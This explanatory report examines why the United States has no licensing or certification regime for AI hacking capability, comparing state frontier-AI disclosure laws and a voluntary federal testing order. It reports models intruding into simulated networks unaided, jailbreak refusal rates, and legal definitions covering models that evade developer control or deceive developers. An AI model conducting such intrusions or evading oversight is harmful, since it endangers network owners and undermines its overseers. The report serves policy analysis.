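# Why the United States has no certification or licensing regime for offensive AI cyber capability

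## What would certifying or licensing a model's hacking ability involve?

Artificial intelligence models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, can now break into well-defended computer networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models got into a simulated corporate network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute, a British government research organization, had given the network strong security controls and had not planted a way in. Yet as of early December 2026, no statute in the United States requires anyone to test a model for this ability, or to get a certificate or license, before releasing it. New aircraft designs, drugs and nuclear reactors, by contrast, all need some kind of government approval.

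Proposals to treat AI models in a similar way are several years old. They use words like "registration" and "licensing" loosely, and often don't specify what an official would examine or what would follow from the result.

### Capability and safeguards

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, or to carry out the steps of an intrusion, either alone or while helping a person. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security firm Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports separate measures for vulnerability, exploitation and orchestration. These correspond roughly to finding a flaw, turning it into a working attack, and combining many steps into an operation. A model may be good at one of these skills and poor at another.

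Developers rate hacking ability on their own scales. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, unaided, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High".

Safeguards, meaning refusals, monitoring, and checks on who is asking, limit how much of a model's ability its users can draw on. The British testers switched the cyber safeguards off, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the models in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team on watch and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a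 head start. OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, or all but about one in twelve, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A regulator would have to choose whether to certify a model's raw capability or its safeguards. A high score on a hacking test is a reason for concern, unlike in most product testing, so a capability standard would set a ceiling. A safeguard standard would accept a dangerous capability but require safeguards that hold up under attack. This would do little for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A capability ceiling could also fail, because a model that tested below it may later exceed it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points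 out that further training, better prompting and added software tools can all raise a model's abilities after release.

### Disclosure, registration, certification and licensing

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report what it does about risk, but the government does not decide whether the model may be released.

Registration requires a developer to tell the government that a model exists, and usually a good deal about it, before deploying it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers of the most advanced models confidentially file each model's size, the data behind it, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, so a model with severe hacking ability could be registered as long as its developer described it honestly.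 Someone still has to check that the filings are honest. Guha and colleagues cite a study of registered clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sample broke federal reporting rules, despite potential penalties of thousands of dollars a day.

Certification is a formal finding, by a government or an accredited body, that a product met a stated standard in a stated test. The international definition, quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), calls it a "third-party attestation", so a developer cannot certify its own model. Testing alone is not certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, treats testing as a source of evidence. Somebody must then decide whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, and issue a statement saying so. The British exercise produced such evidence but did not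 certify anything, and OpenAI did not need a particular result to release the models.

Licensing prohibits an activity, such as releasing a model, without an authority's permission. Certification alone doesn't restrict the activity, though customers may insist on a certificate and a law may require one for a license. Guha and colleagues distinguish licensing from registration by how much work the government must do. Officials must review and deliberate before granting a license, while registration can be almost a formality.

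The labels in actual laws are unreliable. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs costs and benefits before agreeing to do so, so the process is in substance a license. A disclosure rule can also keep most firms out of a market if complying with it is expensive enough. Whether an official can refuse approval, and on what grounds, is a more useful guide to a particular bill than its label.

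### From trigger to revocation

A scheme that combines certification with licensing is called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed version for frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A complete approval process has seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
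|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Facts about a model, such as the computing power behind its training or an early capability score | A ruling on whether the model must enter the process |
| 2. Test | Access to the model, a test plan, and tasks or a simulated network | A report of what the model did |
| 3. Pass standard | Written requirements, plus the test report | A finding on each requirement |
| 4. Decision | The findings and any other evidence the law admits | A certificate or license, or a refusal with reasons |
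| 5. Conditions on release | The approval and the risks that remain | Terms on access, safeguards and security |
| 6. Checks after release | Incident reports, model updates, fresh tests | Confirmation of the approval, or an order to retest |
| 7. Revocation and appeal | Evidence of a breach or a new danger | Suspension or withdrawal, and a hearing for the developer |

The simplest trigger is the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that a later administration rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to apply, and Salvador favors it because it would keep the number of applications small. He also gives the best evidence against relying on it for long. The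 strongest model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion was beating it on a standard multiple-choice benchmark. A trigger based on capability would track hacking ability more closely, but it requires some testing before the formal test can begin. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the basis of the current voluntary federal framework, uses a capability trigger based on a classified cyber benchmark.

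Regulators would need to write the pass standard before the test, although it comes third in the table. In Salvador's design, this happens while the model is still in training. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, the developer proposes an experiment to meet each one, and the two sides agree on the list as a "certification basis". The experiments take place after training ends, and the regulator checks the results.

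Writing the requirements is difficult. Carnahan and Phelps advise standard-setters to specify a product's performance rather than its design. A standard for water pipes, for instance, can state the pressure a pipe must withstand without naming the metal. A standard that caps a model's capability would likewise name the attacks the model must fail to complete, the kind of network, and the time and tools available to it. The standard also has to cover every characteristic that matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot safety standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element. A cyber standard that tested whether a model can find flaws, but not whether it can exploit them, would have much the same defect. OpenAI's "Critical" definition is a reasonable starting point, but it could not yet serve as a pass standard because an examiner would need to know how many systems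 count as "many" and what makes a target "hardened". Salvador himself considers demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling problem for the whole approach.

One body can test a model and another can decide whether to certify or license it. An agency could make every decision itself, using reports from private laboratories. Or it could accredit private certifiers, checking their competence and procedures but leaving decisions about individual models to them.

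If the answer is yes, Salvador would have the regulator issue a "model deployment card" setting out the legal conditions of deployment and the security measures that must continue afterwards. Certification commonly includes such follow-up, and ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, notes that a certifier may verify a product both before and after it reaches the market. This is difficult for AI because developers update their models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update becomes large enough to require a new application. The Food and Drug Administration, which had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024, has begun to explore plans under which the first approval covers certain later changes. Guha and colleagues doubt that the agency's methods and timelines would suit frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device.

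The earlier steps depend largely on the regulator's power to withdraw approval. In 2024, for example, the aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft pending inspections. For AI, Hadfield suggests making commercial buyers responsible for checking that a model's registration is valid, possibly each time their software calls the model, so that a suspension could halt use quickly. This could work for models that run on a developer's servers, but it would be much less effective for open-weight models, because people who already have copies can ignore the register. Developers would also need protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins, because the constitutional right to fair procedure may depend on it.

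### Licensing the model, the developer or the user

Most proposals for AI licensing would license each model a company wants to deploy. The examination would then cover the specific model that could cause harm, which matters because two models from the same company can differ greatly in hacking ability. It would also have to be repeated for each major release.

A license can instead belong to the developer, much as a medical license belongs to a doctor. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required the largest platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a license to operate, and their executives to certify compliance every year. Licensing developers suits conduct that spans many models, such as protecting them from theft. But a developer in good standing could still release a model that turned out to be dangerous.

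Licensing could also cover a model's users. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, described this option in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its examples include licenses for firms that receive a model's weights (its parameters) and "structured access", under which rules determine who may run a model, train it further or build it into other products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that existing capability thresholds guide what developers do but barely address who may obtain the capability. This matters in cybersecurity because people testing their own defenses want many of the same skills as an intruder. OpenAI already sorts users under its own rules, applying stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

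Any of these licenses also has to specify the activity it controls. A rule on release comes too late if someone steals the model first, and it never applies if the developer only uses the model internally, so some proposals introduce controls before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval to start training.

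### What already exists

A certification or licensing regime would draw on the powers or expertise of four federal bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST, is the government's AI testing body. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals intelligence agency, and under Executive Order 14409 its director determines which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, administers export controls and can require a license to send sensitive technology abroad.

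The United States has no regime in the sense that Congress has not given any federal agency a dedicated system for certifying or licensing models, before release, based on their hacking ability. The government still has a fair amount of control. Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer, with or without AI, though prosecution comes after the attack. Export controls can apply to particular transactions. Officials can also ask a company to delay a release, and the company may agree.

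Executive Order 14409 falls in this middle ground. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore describes the framework as expressly voluntary. Another firm, A&O Shearman, points to a provision under which participating developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive early access. The firm reads this as giving federal officials a role in deciding who gets a powerful model first, and on what terms, even though no one needs a license.

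## What do state AI safety laws require on cyber risk?

The federal framework is voluntary, but three states have passed binding laws on frontier models. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three are disclosure laws that cover catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks, but none requires a model to pass a hacking test.

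The California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. New York's legislature passed its own version, but the governor then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in Illinois. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), sees a de facto national standard for transparency emerging. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois, so any gap in the shared wording matters well beyond one state.

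### Coverage and duties

All three laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

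Because these triggers ignore capability, a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking would escape all three laws. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only uses, hosts or builds on another developer's model is not a frontier developer under New York's RAISE Act. A firm could therefore turn someone else's model into a product for breaking into networks without having any obligations under the act.

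Large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes in response, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights against theft. It must also explain how the developer reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

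Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

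The main differences are in timing, filing, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Filing by large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
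| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
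| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register, but not to obtain a license. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section, requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and people to contact. It requires no information about any model's abilities and gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and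 honest filing. The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

New York has been preparing to enforce its law. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened registration in November 2026. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

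### What counts as a catastrophic cyber risk

All these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It is essentially the same in SB 53, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

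- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers a model that helps a person with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The cyber part does not cover a model that finds a flaw for a criminal gang, writes the attack code and advises the gang as it moves through a hospital's network, because people are directing the attack. The law firm O'Melveny reads SB 53 the same way and calls the risks it covers a "narrow set".

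An earlier draft of SB 53 did cover assistance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, lists the draft's "dangerous capabilities". One was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight. The final text drops "assist" and adds the condition. The same committee's September analysis reports that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns, and lists the merging of these definitions among the changes. This history would make it difficult to argue that the enacted law covers assistance by implication. The law's findings still mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a possible catastrophic risk from malicious use, but findings do not impose duties.

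A person who picks the targets and approves each step of an attack is clearly supervising, but someone who types one instruction and walks away arguably is not. An attack that a criminal starts but a model carries out could therefore still count. Cases between these two levels of involvement are uncertain because none of the three laws defines "meaningful" or "cyberattack".

In practice the gap is smaller for the most capable models. A model that can take over a network unaided can also help a human attacker, so assessing the first danger will often reveal the second. The gap matters more for models that make a mediocre attacker much better but cannot finish an attack alone. Frameworks must also describe safeguards against catastrophic risk, but a developer could do so without explaining how it stops paying customers from using a model in attacks they direct themselves. Some developers cover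 this kind of misuse anyway, but it is less clear whether a state could enforce such a promise, since the laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk.

The thresholds exclude a lot of serious cybercrime too. Suppose a model working alone attacks 40 hospitals over several months and costs each of them $50 million. The total is $2 billion, but no single hospital's loss comes close to $1 billion, and a court would have to decide whether the campaign was one incident. The July 2025 draft would have avoided this difficulty because it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". (It was narrower in another respect, since it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.)

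Property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data could count toward the $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count. It is less clear whether espionage counts, because a spy may copy secret files without damaging the originals.

Three further exclusions apply. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than another AI model, so a model's summary of a published attack method would normally be exempt. Lawful federal government activity is also exempt. The last exclusion applies when a model was used with other software but did not materially contribute to the harm. Hacking agents usually work through other software, such as network scanners, but a developer could hardly rely on this exclusion if its model chose the targets and ran the tools.

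The rules on incident reports are narrower still, because a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm. If a model with severe hacking ability has its weights stolen, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft would have required a report of any unauthorized access to the weights. The main exception to the harm requirement is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

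### What the Illinois auditors check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside check. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to do one every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The Illinois statute requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency reports. In line with that wording, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe an audit of the developer's compliance. The governor's office instead spoke of "safety audits" of AI systems, as MeriTalk SLG reported, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits of frontier AI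 models.

The auditor therefore examines the company, and the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules. The section also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. If a framework says that every new model will be tested on a simulated corporate network before release, the auditor should find out whether the test took place and whether the company responded to the result as it said it would, but does not have to repeat the test. The law grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, but does not expressly mention access to the model.

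The audit falls well short of certification as standards bodies define it, even though the lead auditor must sign the report "certifying the results of the audit". The auditor certifies a finding about a company's conduct, measured largely against rules the company wrote. The law requires auditors to be competent, including having experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but it has no system for accrediting them.

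The audit could still be valuable, because an auditor with access to unredacted records is far more likely than an outsider to notice that a company skipped a promised cyber test. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. But the audit is annual and not tied to any release, so the auditor might report a skipped test months after the model was released.

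### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. In the developer's own tests, the model takes over a hardened simulated network in every run, without human help. The developer wants to sell access to the model.

None of the three states requires the company to report the test result as an incident. Nobody was hurt and no property was lost, so the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines do not start. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, it does not have to publish a transparency report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and giving it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The state would learn of the risk only through the confidential summaries of internal use.

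In California, the developer must already have a published framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Because the model attacks without supervision, it comes close to the cyber part of the definition, and a framework that ignored this ability would be hard to defend. But the developer sets the threshold. One company might set it at taking over a single hardened network, which this model has done. Another might require evidence that the model could cause $1 billion in damage, and conclude that a simulation doesn't provide that evidence.

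When the model goes on sale, the transparency report must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework and their results. If the network test was one of them, the public should see a summary of its outcome. The developer may redact details to protect public safety or national security, which is reasonable where those details would help an attacker. If the test was a separate exercise outside the framework, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to mention it. The developer still could not claim that the model poses no serious cyber risk, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

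SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to test the model. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties, and the legislative committee's September summary refers to developers explaining "whether and how" they assess risk. The developer may publish its report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials may first read about the network test on the day customers get access. SB 53 gives officials no way to delay the launch, and the only court orders it provides for concern retaliation against whistleblowers.

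From January 1, 2027, the developer must also file its disclosure statement in New York and describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. The information about the network test would be much the same as in California. The RAISE Act does not require an outside test either, though the state is building some capacity to run one. A new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review frameworks, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The act does not require a developer to give such a center its model. DIGIT can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not let it withhold approval.

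Illinois will require a disclosure statement from the same date, and its summaries must be machine-readable. The state's framework and audit duties start a year later. An auditor could then report that a developer ignored its own cyber threshold, and the attorney general could sue. Under this law, neither the auditor nor the state's emergency management agency could order the developer to withdraw the model.

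An attorney general in any of the three states can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. For example, a developer would be in violation if it promised to withhold a model that could take over a hardened network until stronger safeguards were in place, then released it without them. But each law gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, with a justification. This appears to let a company relax its threshold, release the model, and publish the change afterwards. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a state might still have grounds to act under those.

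If the model, once on sale, carried out an attack without meaningful supervision and caused $1.2 billion in property damage in a single incident, the developer would have to report it as a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. An attack causing the same damage would normally not count as a critical safety incident if a gang used the model but directed the attack itself.

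### Why require disclosure, and who sets the pass mark

The best argument for these laws is that legislators need evidence before they can write stricter ones. The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes the International AI Safety Report, which says that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a sensible response because it produces information without requiring the state to decide what a safe model looks like. California's expert working group had already found "concerning capability jumps across threat categories" in companies' own reporting, according to a press release on the California State Senate website that quotes the group's report.

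It is uncertain how much people will learn about cyber risk from the new laws. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public will see mainly anonymized annual summaries. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will cover critical safety incidents, which exclude most thefts of model weights and most attacks directed by people. State offices will see more than the public, but each will keep its own files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

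Disclosure laws also make developers' safety commitments enforceable. Before SB 53, a developer could drop its published safety framework without breaking any law specific to AI safety. California can now penalize a large developer that violates its own framework or misrepresents its compliance. California and Illinois also protect certain safety employees who report violations, but New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

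The compliance burden is low by the standards of product regulation. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can meet the reporting requirement through the system card, or technical summary, that it publishes with a new model. Anthropic's support for the bill, listed in the committee's September analysis, also suggests that the laws change little for companies that already publish a good deal. They do more to increase disclosure by companies that publish less, and to make it harder for the others to stop publishing.

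The most serious weakness is that each developer sets its own threshold for cyber risk. According to the same analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer with a strict threshold can break the law by failing to meet it, while a competitor with a lax one can release a more dangerous model and still comply. The laws may give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to violate.

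A state would also struggle to detect a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Illinois's audits will partly address this problem from 2028, but developers will still choose the threshold. Companies appear reluctant to give up that choice. According to 張, at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not commit to automatically blocking a release that had not passed independent safety tests.

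*An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would direct the office administering the RAISE Act to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028. A separate State Senate bill would add third-party verifiers and have the office update its rules as the verification market and the science of catastrophic risk develop.

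## What does the federal voluntary testing framework do?

The three state laws let each developer choose its own hacking tests. The federal government has created its own test under Executive Order 14409, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can decline to take part, and the order sets no score that would block a release. Officials have kept most of the details secret, so the text of the order is still the best public evidence of how the process works.

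### From Claude Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but limited early access to users it chose itself. The model could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the preparation for an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The executive order gives the government a part in later decisions about who gets early access to such models, provided the developer agrees.

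The administration took months to settle on a policy. A&O Shearman describes a reported debate between officials who feared that advanced models would speed up cyberattacks and others who wanted to avoid regulation. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that President Trump planned to sign a draft on May 21 and that the White House had already invited top AI executives. Trump then postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the decision to concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive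 in AI. Trump signed a revised version on June 2.

Accounts differ on how much had changed. Mitchell calls the May draft broader, while Lennett calls it nearly identical. The changes reporters have identified fit either description. The main change cut the requested time for reviewing a model from 90 days in the draft, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), to up to 30 in the final order. In a smaller change, the final order has the commerce secretary work through NIST's director, wording that Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) did not find in the draft Politico had reported.

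The shorter window helps developers, who would lose sales during a 90-day wait while rivals, including Chinese ones, kept releasing models. But it gives testers less time, and they may need weeks just to learn how to bring out a new model's full ability. The order makes up for some of the lost time by letting developers approach the government while a model is still under development.

### What Section 3 asks for

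In the White House's published text, Section 3 of the order contains the whole testing scheme in fewer than 400 words. It assigned the work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and gave them 60 days. NIST is only one of the offices they had to consult, and the section does not mention NIST's AI testing body, CAISI.

The agencies' first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. The agencies must also maintain it. Tasks that separate strong models from weak ones today may be too easy for all of them within a year. The order doesn't specify what the tasks are, how much computing power the model gets, or whether testers switch off its safeguards. Any of these choices could change whether a model crosses a threshold.

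The public also does not know which skills the benchmark covers, including whether it tests a model's ability to weaken encryption. A model that can do this may be as dangerous as one that breaks into networks. AI companies have recently made discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

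The second task was to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold determines which models the government would like to see early, so it corresponds to the trigger in an approval process rather than the pass mark. The order treats a model that barely crosses the threshold the same as one that could take over any network in the country.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, the determination covers only where to set the threshold. Washington Technology reads it as also covering which systems meet the threshold, which is more practical because someone has to apply the threshold to actual models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not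 a civilian body such as NIST.

The NSA is a sensible choice because it has people who understand advanced attacks and are cleared to handle secret material. The drawback is that the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and an early copy of a powerful hacking model could help it do so. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses and discloses what it gets access to, but doesn't specify them. Whether officials could use a developer's unreleased model in their own operations would depend on their agreement with the developer.

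Breaking Defense (2026) argues that although most of the system is voluntary, developers cannot opt out of NSA oversight. This is partly right. The order gives developers no veto over the benchmark, and the NSA could presumably test any model already on sale. Before release, however, the agency needs the developer to hand the model over, which the order makes voluntary. Being designated as covered imposes no duty either.

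### Thirty days before what?

The order asks participating developers to give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days". This period is counted back from the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Many reports describe it as 30 days before release, but partners may have the model for some time before the public does.

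If a developer plans to give partners access on March 31, the government could have the model from March 1. If the developer then opens it to all customers on April 21, officials would have had it for 51 days before the public launch. But the order sets no minimum for either stage. A developer could give officials the model on March 28, give it to one partner on March 31, sell it to everyone the next day, and still comply with Section 3.

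The order gives officials access but does not specify what should happen if they find something alarming. They could warn the developer, share their assessment, or ask for a delay, but they have no power to extend the 30 days. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) gives a fair summary of the order when it describes the purpose as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of possible security risks.

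The early look is most useful when combined with the last part of the scheme, in which developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order also directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators get access to covered models where appropriate, naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If this works, defenders will use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it to find them.

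How well early access works depends heavily on which partners receive it. The order sets no criteria for choosing them, doesn't specify how many there should be, and gives rejected organizations no way to ask for reconsideration. The word "collaborate" also leaves unclear who decides if the developer and the government disagree. Early access is commercially valuable because a security company that has a powerful model a month before its competitors can offer customers a better product. A rural hospital may gain little from access alone, because it also needs staff who can run the model and fix the problems it finds.

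Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. This stops the NSA from treating Section 3 as a licensing power, but it does not forbid such a requirement under another law, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. A different agency could therefore still restrict a model under a different statute.

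### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it as of early December. Major developers commented on a draft. The finished version reportedly excludes open-weight models. Five senators sent questions about the framework on August 3, two days after the order's deadline, and in September CBS News reported further calls for publication.

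The order directs the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". This was probably unavoidable, because a voluntary scheme is worthless if the main companies refuse to join. The order has no similar provision for independent researchers, smaller firms or the public. The companies whose models face testing have therefore seen at least a draft of rules that outsiders have had to piece together from news reports.

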